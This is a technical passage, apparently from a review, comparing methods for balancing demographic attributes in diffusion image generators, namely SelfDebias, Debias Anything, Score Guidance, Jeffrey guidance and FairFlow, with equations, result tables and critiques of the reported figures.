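The constant $\alpha$ is 8. Averaging these shares over the batch gives $P_j$, and the loss is its Kullback-Leibler divergence from a target $U$:

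$$L=\sum_j P_j\log\frac{P_j}{U_j},\qquad U_j=\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_j=\frac{1}{d_j+1}$$

Here $d_j$ is the number of times the second stage split to reach cluster $j$. The weights give broad clusters a larger share of the batch than fine ones. If the first stage separates men from women and only the women's cluster splits again, into two sub-clusters, the weights are 1, ½ and ½, so men get half of the target. If those two split once more, the four sub-clusters have a weight of ⅓ each, and the men's share falls to 43 percent. The minimum size lets large clusters split more often, so the target can favour the group that was already larger. Weights of $1/2^{d_j}$ would avoid this if every split made two clusters.

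With only two clusters and an even target, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{h_i}L=\frac{\alpha}{N}\,\log\frac{P}{1-P}\;\cdot\;p_i(1-p_i)\;\cdot\;\nabla_{h_i}\big[\cos(\hat z_i,c_1)-\cos(\hat z_i,c_2)\big]$$

where $p_i$ is the image's share of the first cluster and $P$ the batch average. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ also appears in distribution guidance, but here it may shrink much less for clear cases. If the two centres have a cosine similarity of 0.9, an image exactly at the centre of the men's cluster has a share of only 0.69. Its factor is 86 percent of a borderline image's, whereas under distribution guidance an image scored at 0.98 has 8 percent.

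These soft shares do little harm when the target is even, because the errors on the two sides cancel. The FD for gender stayed between 0.014 and 0.017 as $\alpha$ varied from 4 to 16. Soft shares may work less well for uneven targets. In the same example, a batch of 70 percent men, with every image at its cluster centre, would have an average share of 58 percent, so guidance toward a 70 percent target would keep adding men. The supplement includes sample pictures for a target of 70 percent men but doesn't report the share of men generated.

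### Results on faces

Korada and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, first with two clusters, which corresponded to gender, and then with the finer clusters. The unguided FID was 72.37.

| What the FD measures | FD, no guidance | FD, SelfDebias | FID, SelfDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, with two clusters | 0.317 | 0.009 | 70.52 |
| Gender, with many clusters | 0.317 | 0.015 | 87.08 |
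| Race (four groups), with many clusters | 0.387 | 0.237 | 87.08 |
| Age (three groups), with many clusters | 0.488 | 0.272 | 87.08 |
| All three combined, with many clusters | 0.385 | 0.297 | 87.08 |

With two clusters, SelfDebias balanced gender almost perfectly and slightly improved the FID. Its FD is lower than distribution guidance's 0.024, but the difference matters little in practice. Even a perfectly fair generator would have an average FD of 0.009 by chance in samples of about 3,900 images.

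Stronger guidance did not help. With five bottleneck updates per denoising step instead of one, the FD fell only to 0.0087, while the FID rose from 70.52 to 88.32.

With many clusters, one set of guided images improved on every measure, so an operator doesn't need a separate run for each attribute. The FD fell by 39 percent for race and 44 percent for age, but by only 23 percent for the combinations. Distribution guidance, which used labels, reached an FD of about 0.19 for both race and age. Korada and colleagues say they used the same classifier set-up as Parihar and colleagues, who measured race and age on Stable Diffusion with CLIP. If they also used CLIP here, it both steered and scored the images, which could make SelfDebias look better than it is.

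The images also got worse, with the FID rising by almost 15 points. UCE's FIDs for race and age were about as high, so the choice of reference images may explain part of the increase.

The makeup of the clusters may explain why race and age improved less than gender. Of the five that Korada and colleagues illustrate, one holds mostly men, one people with darker skin and one people with Asian features. The other two mix white and Indian faces, so using them equally does not balance those two groups. Splitting the clusters further did not solve this, as the FD for race was 0.237 with three levels and 0.258 with four.

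### Professions

The next test reused one set of clusters for other prompts. Korada and colleagues found the clusters with "a photo of a person" and then generated four professions. They measured the deviation ratio, which Gandikota and colleagues define as

$$\Delta=\frac{|p_{\text{desired}}-p_{\text{actual}}|}{p_{\text{desired}}}$$

With an even target, $\Delta$ is 0 if the genders are perfectly balanced and 1 if every image shows the same gender. The last two columns show $\Delta$ converted into shares.

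| Profession | $\Delta$, no guidance | $\Delta$, SelfDebias | Larger gender's share, no guidance | Larger gender's share, SelfDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 0.86 | 0.06 | 93% | 53% |
| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.04 | 71% | 52% |
| Analyst | 0.58 | 0.22 | 79% | 61% |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.18 | 89% | 59% |

So the clusters carry over to prompts that were not used to find them, though images of doctors and analysts stayed noticeably skewed. All four ratios are within 0.02 of UCE's.

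The unguided figures come from the table in Gandikota and colleagues, which also includes a fifth profession, sheriff, with an unguided ratio of 0.99, and an average over a longer list of professions. Korada and colleagues report neither a sheriff ratio nor that average for SelfDebias. Sheriff would have been the hardest of the five, because few of its images are likely to lie near the boundary.

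### Prompts with no obvious attribute

For "a peaceful moment", Stable Diffusion mostly produced landscapes without people. SelfDebias reduced these from 20 of 32 images to 16. (The paper's text describes this as correcting an excess of people, but its counts show an excess of landscapes.) For "a fantasy creature", most images showed dragon-like beasts, and SelfDebias raised the share of humanlike creatures from 30 to 40 percent.

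These tests best fit the method's purpose, but they provide little evidence. Two independent samples of 32 images would often differ by four by chance. If both sets started from the same noise, guidance did cause the changes, but 32 images are still too few to estimate how large its effect is. The fantasy creatures remained well short of an even split, like the burgers in the supplement's food example.

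It is also unclear why half of all images of peaceful moments should include people. The figure comes from the number of clusters. If the first stage had found three groups, such as people, lakes and mountains, the target for people would have been a third. A cluster could also consist of images no one wants, such as pictures with a watermark, and SelfDebias would then produce more of them.

### What the operator gains and loses

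SelfDebias doesn't require anyone to name an attribute or label examples of it, but this gives the operator less control over the result. According to d'Audiffret and colleagues, the method discovers the attribute, and an operator can set a target only over the clusters it finds. To ask for 70 percent men, someone has to look at the clusters and work out which one contains men. If no cluster matches a group, the operator can't set that group's share. Debias Anything, d'Audiffret and colleagues' own method, also connects the bottleneck to an image-text encoder but lets the operator name the attribute in a sentence.

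Korada and colleagues acknowledge that clusters may not match concepts people recognise, and that the method can balance only what the model already generates. Because of the minimum cluster size, a group that makes up less than 5 percent of the 2,000 images is also unlikely to get its own cluster.

Whether SelfDebias saves preparation time depends on how people use it. It takes 3.63 hours to prepare for each family of related prompts, while distribution guidance takes nearly three hours for each attribute. An operator who wants to balance gender, race and age in portraits would save about five hours with SelfDebias. One who wants to balance only gender across many kinds of scene might spend less time preparing a gender predictor. SelfDebias also generates images somewhat more slowly, at 3.34 seconds per image against 2.85.

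### Prompts that state an attribute

Korada and colleagues did not test prompts such as "a male doctor", but the design suggests that the method would preserve the stated gender without having to detect it. If the clusters came from 2,000 images generated from that prompt, nearly all of the images would show men. The clusters would then separate the images by something else, perhaps age or setting, and balancing them would not change the gender mix.

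Clusters reused from "a photo of a person" don't offer this protection. Nearly every image of a male doctor would fall closest to the men's cluster, and the loss would push the batch toward women. The soft shares could make this worse than under distribution guidance, because the loss would still push strongly on images that clearly show men.

Finding new clusters for every prompt takes hours and can still miss groups that the model rarely generates. In the tests by Gandikota and colleagues, unmodified Stable Diffusion had a deviation ratio of 0.99 for nurses, which corresponds to about 10 men in 2,000 images. Those ten would not form a cluster, so SelfDebias would have no group of male nurses to enlarge. The generic clusters do include men, but they would push images toward men for both "a nurse" and "a female nurse". EquiSteer's gate could switch guidance off for "a female nurse", but it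 relies on paired prompts for each attribute, so someone would have to name gender as an attribute.

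## Debias Anything: attributes named in words and images assigned one by one

SelfDebias balances whatever groups its clustering finds. Debias Anything, which d'Audiffret and colleagues released in October 2026, lets the operator describe the groups in sentences, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and set a share for each. It still uses the bottleneck features, but it needs no attribute labels, and training it once per generator is enough for every attribute.

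### From noisy features to an embedding

d'Audiffret and colleagues use SigLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP that turns pictures and sentences into vectors of 768 numbers, all of length one. It learned from clean pictures, so it reads half-finished ones poorly. A small network called the adapter, $\varphi$, therefore takes the bottleneck features $h(x_t)$ and predicts the embedding that the finished picture will have. Its loss is

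$$L = 1-\mathbb{E}\,\big\langle \varphi(h(x_t),t),\;E(x_0)\big\rangle$$

where $x_0$ is a clean training picture and $E$ is the encoder. The inner product of two vectors of length one is their cosine similarity, so the loss is zero when the prediction points exactly the right way. For each example, the researchers add noise to a clean picture, run the frozen denoiser on it and compare the adapter's output with the clean picture's embedding. SelfDebias trains its projector on features stored during sampling, which ties it to one way of sampling.

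A very noisy image could still become many different pictures, so the adapter can only learn the average of their embeddings. This is more useful than the one-step clean estimate, which averages their pixels. Averaging the pixels of a man's face and a woman's face produces a blur unlike the encoder's training images, while averaging their embeddings produces a point between the two, which correctly shows that the gender is undecided.

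Training the adapter took 4.2 hours on 28,000 photographs for the P2 face model. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it took 11 hours, plus 6.2 hours to generate 50,000 training images. Another group measured 2.93 hours per attribute for distribution guidance, so an operator would need about six attributes before the adapter saved time.

The Stable Diffusion adapter reads four decoder blocks as well as the bottleneck. With the bottleneck alone, it could balance gender but tended to draw glasses as a bright mask on the lower face. Its training prompts covered "a person" and the same four occupations that d'Audiffret and colleagues later used for testing, so their results don't show how well the adapter works on other occupations.

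### From sentences to scores

For an attribute with several values, the operator writes one sentence $t_k$ for each value and a neutral sentence $t_0$, such as "a photo of a person". Each value then has a direction $\Delta_k$ in the embedding space, and an image's score $S_k$ measures how far its predicted embedding points that way:

$$\Delta_k=\frac{E(t_k)-E(t_0)}{\lVert E(t_k)-E(t_0)\rVert},\qquad S_k=\big\langle \varphi(h(x_t),t),\,\Delta_k\big\rangle$$

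The subtraction removes what the two sentences have in common. An attribute with two values doesn't need a neutral sentence, because the direction can run from the sentence for one value to the sentence for the other.

The exact wording seems to matter little. Guidance changed the same two of six example faces with each of five pairs of sentences for gender, including "a female person" and "a male person".

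### Filling the quotas

At each guided step, the method decides which images to push toward which value. If the target gives value $k$ a share of $\alpha_k$ in a batch of $B$ images, about $\alpha_k B$ images must go to it. Among all assignments $\pi$ that fill these quotas, the method picks the one with the highest total score:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\sum_{i=1}^{B} S_{\pi(i)}(x_i)$$

The method therefore assigns each image the value it already matches best, as far as the quotas allow. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure for matching problems, finds the best assignment exactly. With two values, ranking the images by score and cutting the list at the quota is enough.

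This example reuses the four images that illustrated distribution guidance. Their scores for "man" are the invented figures below, their scores for "woman" are the same numbers with the sign reversed, and the target is an even split.

| Predicted probability of "male" | Score for "man" | Debias Anything | Distribution guidance, relative push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.20 | toward "woman" | 0.0475 toward "male" |
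| 0.20 | −0.10 | toward "woman" | 0.16 toward "male" |
| 0.45 | −0.02 | toward "man" | 0.2475 toward "male" |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | toward "man" | 0.09 toward "male" |

The two highest-ranked images go to "man", for a total of 0.15 − 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.43. Swapping the images at 0.45 and 0.20 would lower the total to 0.27, and the other four assignments score lower still. Only the face at 0.45 has to change gender.

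The method then shifts each image's clean estimate toward its assigned value:

$$\hat x_0 \leftarrow \hat x_0 + w\,\sigma^2\,\nabla_{x_i} S_{\pi^*(i)}(x_i)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level and $w$ is the strength. In distribution guidance, all four images receive the gradient of one batch-wide distance, so all four move toward "male", including the two that should remain women. Debias Anything instead moves the images apart. Its update also lacks the factor $p(1-p)$, so the push doesn't fade for faces far from the boundary. The method also wouldn't leave a batch of ambiguous faces unchanged, because it would push half of them each way.

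Debias Anything also never stops pushing each image toward its assigned attribute. Once a batch contains two clear men and two clear women, distribution guidance stops, but Debias Anything keeps raising the men's scores for "man" and the women's scores for "woman".

This would matter for a prompt such as "a photo of a male doctor", which d'Audiffret and colleagues did not test. An even quota would push half of the male doctors toward "woman" at full strength, whereas distribution guidance would push confidently classified images only weakly. But the operator could set the quota to 100 percent men, which the chi-square distance can't handle as a target.

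### Score Guidance: one assignment and eight example pictures

*Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance*, which appeared in May 2026, also fills quotas, but it assigns the images only once, early in sampling. With several values, it fills one quota after another, which can give a lower total score than assigning all the images together. Suppose one image scores 0.30 for "young" and 0.29 for "middle-aged", another scores 0.28 and 0.05, and each value needs one image. Filling "young" first uses the first image and leaves the second for "middle-aged", for a total of 0.35. The Hungarian algorithm would find the opposite assignment, which totals 0.57.

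The method starts from an identity for the gradient that a diffusion model follows:

$$\nabla\log p(x_t)=\sum_a p(a\mid x_t)\,\nabla\log p(x_t\mid a)$$

The model's direction is an average of the directions for each group $a$, weighted by how likely the image is to end up in that group. Early in sampling, when the image is mostly noise, these weights are close to the groups' overall shares, $p(a)$, so the larger group dominates the average. The paper gives the weights as $p(a)$, which is nearly right only at this stage.

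In the stronger version of the method, the operator supplies eight example pictures for each attribute value. The method runs DDIM in reverse on them and averages their one-step clean estimates at every timestep, which gives an anchor $\bar e$. Each image's own estimate then moves toward the anchor of its assigned value:

$$\hat x_0 \leftarrow \hat x_0-(\hat x_0-\bar e)\left(1-\frac{r}{\lVert \hat x_0-\bar e\rVert}\right)$$

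This leaves the estimate at distance $r$ from the anchor. With a smaller $r$, the generated images match the group more reliably but vary less, since the anchor is an average of only eight pictures. That may be why Score Guidance had much worse FIDs than distribution guidance when d'Audiffret and colleagues ran both.

In the Debias Anything tests, using quotas did not guarantee that batches would match skewed targets. If the reported fairness discrepancies (FDs) are simple differences between target and actual shares, and the results fell below the targets, then aiming for 80 percent men produced about 71 percent, and aiming for 90 percent Black faces produced about 65 percent. Distribution guidance produced about 63 and 57 percent for the same targets.

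### Why guidance narrows variety

Guidance with a score $S$ and a strength $w$ aims to multiply each image's probability by $e^{wS}$. This raises the share of people with glasses, but it also favours some pictures of glasses over others. For eyeglasses on P2, d'Audiffret and colleagues set $w$ to 500 when they wanted the best balance. At that strength, a picture that scores 0.01 higher than another is favoured by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, even if both clearly show glasses. The pictures that fit the sentence best therefore displace the rest. In one printed example for gender, every guided face looks straight at the camera, although two of the six unguided faces did not.

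A second guidance term works against this. At a given step, the method takes the one-step clean estimate, adds fresh noise to get $x_s$, and runs the denoiser and adapter again. The diversity term is the disagreement between the two predicted embeddings:

$$f_{\text{div}}=1-\big\langle \varphi(h(x_t),t),\;\varphi(h(x_s),s)\big\rangle$$

Denoising tends to pull a picture toward what the model usually makes, so it leaves a typical face nearly unchanged and alters an unusual one more. Raising $f_{\text{div}}$ moves images toward unusual faces. The idea comes from a 2024 method by Um and Ye, which measured this change in pixels, where background and lighting count as much as the face.

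On a small face model with 64-by-64-pixel images, the term helped with gender, lowering the FD from 0.031 to 0.006 without harming quality. It also raised the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively distinct images a set contains, from 6.26 to 6.43. For glasses, the Vendi score rose from 6.62 to 6.91, but the FID worsened from 11.5 to 12.4.

These scores don't measure how much variety the fairness term had removed. In a separate run of 1,000 images, the unguided model had a Vendi score of only 5.94. Balancing may have raised the overall score by adding previously rare kinds of face, while the faces within each group became more alike. The printed examples are more direct evidence of lost variety.

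### Results on faces

The table shows the results on P2 beside those of distribution guidance from the same re-run. d'Audiffret and colleagues chose the weaker quality setting to match distribution guidance's FD as closely as possible, so that they could compare the FIDs.

| Method on P2 | Gender FD | Race FD | Eyeglasses FD | Gender FID | Race FID | Eyeglasses FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
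| No guidance | 0.257 | 0.606 | 0.666 | 54.9 | 62.8 | 73.9 |
| Distribution guidance | 0.043 | 0.182 | 0.187 | 50.1 | 52.0 | 50.5 |
| Quality setting | 0.057 | 0.159 | 0.183 | 50.7 | 54.2 | 45.4 |
| Quality setting with diversity term | 0.050 | 0.147 | 0.184 | 48.7 | 52.7 | 45.2 |
| Fairness setting | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.065 | 50.7 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
| Fairness setting with diversity term | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.065 | 50.0 | 58.0 | 59.8 |

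At the quality setting, using two sentences worked about as well as using a predictor trained on labelled photographs. With the sentences, FID was five points better for glasses and slightly worse for gender and race. In six printed examples, both methods turned the same two women into men, which suggests that they pick out the same borderline faces. One of the men from distribution guidance has uneven skin and a distorted mouth.

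The fairness setting came much closer to the targets. An FD of 0.008 corresponds to a gap of about half a percentage point, little more than chance would produce in 10,000 images. The share of images with glasses rose to about 45 percent, if it fell short of the target rather than exceeding it, compared with 37 percent under distribution guidance. The fairness setting worsened FID for race and glasses, but FID stayed 7 to 14 points below Score Guidance's. d'Audiffret and colleagues ran distribution guidance only at its published strength, and a higher strength might also bring it closer to the targets.

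The diversity term made little difference here. The FID for race fell by only 0.2 points at the fairness setting, and d'Audiffret and colleagues had also lowered the fairness weight for that run from 100 to 75.

Suitable weights on P2 varied widely. The fairness setting used 20 for gender, 100 for race and 500 for glasses. The guidance itself uses no attribute labels, but to find such weights an operator has to generate test batches and count the groups in them.

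### Results on Stable Diffusion

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one weight served all three attributes. d'Audiffret and colleagues followed Shi and colleagues' test, with 500 images of each occupation.

| FD | Doctor | Firefighter | Nurse | Receptionist | Average | Average, no guidance | Average, distribution guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.021 | 0.104 | 0.296 | 0.378 | 0.200 | 0.564 | 0.222 |
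| Age | 0.092 | 0.276 | 0.077 | 0.381 | 0.206 | 0.752 | 0.506 |
| Race | 0.208 | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.174 | 0.195 | 0.558 | 0.544 |

The average for gender was barely better than with distribution guidance, but the averages for age and race were less than half as high as with that method. The FID fell from 120 for the unguided model to between 111 and 115, whereas distribution guidance raised it.

Most of the remaining gender gap comes from nurses and receptionists, about 71 and 77 percent of whom were women. The unguided model shows almost no men in either job, and d'Audiffret and colleagues conclude that guidance can only reweight what a model already draws. But Stable Diffusion can draw male nurses. DiffLens, Shi and colleagues' method, edits individual features and had an average gender FD of 0.046 on the same four occupations. None of them can therefore have been more one-sided than about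 63/37, so DiffLens produced a larger share of men in both jobs than guidance did.

### Reading features against reading the clean estimate

To test whether the adapter was worth training, d'Audiffret and colleagues also ran the encoder directly on the one-step clean estimate, with the same sentences and weights. They used the small face model, which generates glasses on only about 7 percent of its faces.

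| Weight, eyeglasses | FD, bottleneck features | FD, clean estimate | FID, bottleneck features | FID, clean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.614 | 0.614 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 200 | 0.320 | 0.573 | 11.6 | 19.2 |
| 600 | 0.156 | 0.489 | 21.2 | 22.1 |

At the highest weight, about 39 percent of the faces had glasses when the method used bottleneck features, but only 15 percent when it used the clean estimate. The two worked about equally well for gender, which was nearly balanced from the start, and at a weight of 5 the clean estimate had the lower FD, 0.020 against 0.030. Bottleneck features may therefore be better only for rare attributes or small details, which a blurred estimate hides.

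The clean estimate can also work well when the correction is applied to the prompt's embedding. In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) use CLIP to compare the estimate with phrases such as "a male person", then adjust the embedding after each step except the earliest ones, where the estimate is unreliable. On six occupations with Stable Diffusion 2.1, their method lowered the gender FD from 0.54 to 0.13 without any training.

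### What the operator can't control

Steering one attribute also changes others. On the small face model, the strongest guidance for glasses raised the gender FD from 0.096 to 0.343, a change in the gender split from about 57/43 to 74/26. The encoder's own associations between words and pictures also affect the scores.

d'Audiffret and colleagues tested only human faces and even targets, so the claim that the method can set any proportion rests on its design. The Stable Diffusion tests also used a single strength of classifier-free guidance. *Stay Fair!*, the 2026 study that they cite for the growth of imbalance with guidance strength, separates the skew that comes from the model from the skew that guidance adds. *Stay Fair!* (2026) describes cases where the part from guidance persists in debiased models.

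The paper's ethics statement warns that a mechanism that can set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero. Other methods with adjustable targets have the same problem, but here someone could exclude a group by describing it in a sentence, without first collecting labelled pictures of it.

### Jeffrey guidance and linked attributes

Jeffrey guidance is a way to control how two attributes occur together. It reweights images by group without quotas or a batch-wide loss. Razafindralambo and colleagues first used it to balance gender in tests on a face model trained on CelebA-HQ.

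| Strength | Share of men | FD | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.6% | 0.288 | 22.3 |
| 1 | 41.1% | 0.125 | 21.2 |
| 2 | 52.2% | 0.032 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 61.5% | 0.162 | 23.2 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 0.551 | 35.1 |

In theory, a strength of 1 should give an even split, but the approximate sampler fell short there and overshot at higher strengths. The method doesn't measure the result during sampling, so the operator has to find the right strength by trial and error. Choosing a gender at random for each image and guiding toward it gave a slightly lower FD, 0.014, but a worse FID, 24.3. In the printed examples, it also changed more faces.

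The unguided model also links gender with age, so that only 4 percent of its faces show women who are not young. To remove the link, Razafindralambo and colleagues weighted each combination of gender $a_1$ and age $a_2$ by

$$\rho(a_1,a_2)=\frac{p(a_1)\,p(a_2)}{p(a_1,a_2)}$$

The numerator is how often the combination would occur if the attributes were independent. At a strength of 3, the correlation between "male" and "young" went from −0.54 to 0.005, and FID rose by 1.3 points.

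The overall shares should have stayed the same, but the share of young faces fell from 82 to 72 percent. Based on the unguided shares, older women should have made up about 13 percent of the faces, but they made up 21 percent. The method removed the link by making many more faces old than Jeffrey's rule prescribes.

### Diffusion transformers

Many newer image models, including FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, use a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net. The transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each as a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of similar blocks, with no narrow layer in the middle. In FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, the prompt's tokens go through the same attention layers as the image's, so the two influence each other.

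d'Audiffret and colleagues suggest training the adapter on the tokens of an intermediate block, but all three of their generators were U-Nets. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) gives a reason why this might work. Self-attention averages over many tokens, which reduces noise somewhat as the U-Net's shrinking layers do, and the study treats the middle-to-deep attention features as the counterpart of h-space.

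Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of steering on these models in *FairFlow*. To find where a transformer sets gender and race, they generated pairs of images from the same noise with prompts that differed only in the attribute. They then copied one layer's image features from one run into the other and measured how far the second image moved toward the first. They found a few influential layers at different depths, four in FLUX.1-dev and six in Stable Diffusion 3, rather than one central layer.

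For each of these layers $l$ and each attribute value $a$, FairFlow learns a vector $c_l^{(a)}$ from such prompt pairs. During the early part of sampling, it adds the vector to the image features $h_l$ and restores their original length:

$$\hat h_l=h_l+\alpha\,c_l^{(a)},\qquad \tilde h_l=\frac{\lVert h_l\rVert}{\lVert \hat h_l\rVert}\,\hat h_l$$

Chen and colleagues tested Debias Anything on 100 occupations with six images each. Their fairness score is 0 when every image shows the same group and 1 when all groups appear equally often. For gender, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.600 on FLUX.1-dev and from 0.113 to 0.597 on Stable Diffusion 3. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a 70/30 split. If they scored each occupation separately and averaged the results, chance would explain much of the gap between 0.6 and 1, because six flips of a fair coin score only 0.69 on average.

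The choice of layers mattered, but less than Debias Anything's name for them, "semantic binding hubs", might suggest. On Stable Diffusion 3, vectors at randomly chosen layers still reached 0.430 for gender. The plain difference between the two runs' features, without training, scored 0.090 and had no useful effect. In a U-Net's bottleneck, however, simple averages of such differences were enough to change gender and age.

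In FairFlow, as in Fair Diffusion, the operator sets the mix by choosing how often to apply each vector. FairFlow doesn't measure the batch. Two other studies supply parts of what distribution guidance would need. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) trained a gender classifier on the middle layers of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and used it to find prompts that produce skewed images. Those layers therefore carry some information about gender, though the classifier wasn't used to steer the images. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026), a later paper by Parihar and several co-authors, applies guidance across a batch of images using the features of an early FLUX block. It aims for variety and sets no target for any group.

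*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) takes its attribute directions from the prompt's embedding and uses attention maps to locate each person in the image and steer each one separately. A classifier that gives one probability for the whole image can't steer people separately. The developers tested the method on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

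None of these studies steered a transformer's features toward a target distribution measured across the batch. Anyone who tries will also have to choose a layer, and the studies differ on this. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* uses the second block of FLUX.1, the gender classifier uses features from the middle of the network, and the influential layers in FairFlow range from near the start to near the end.
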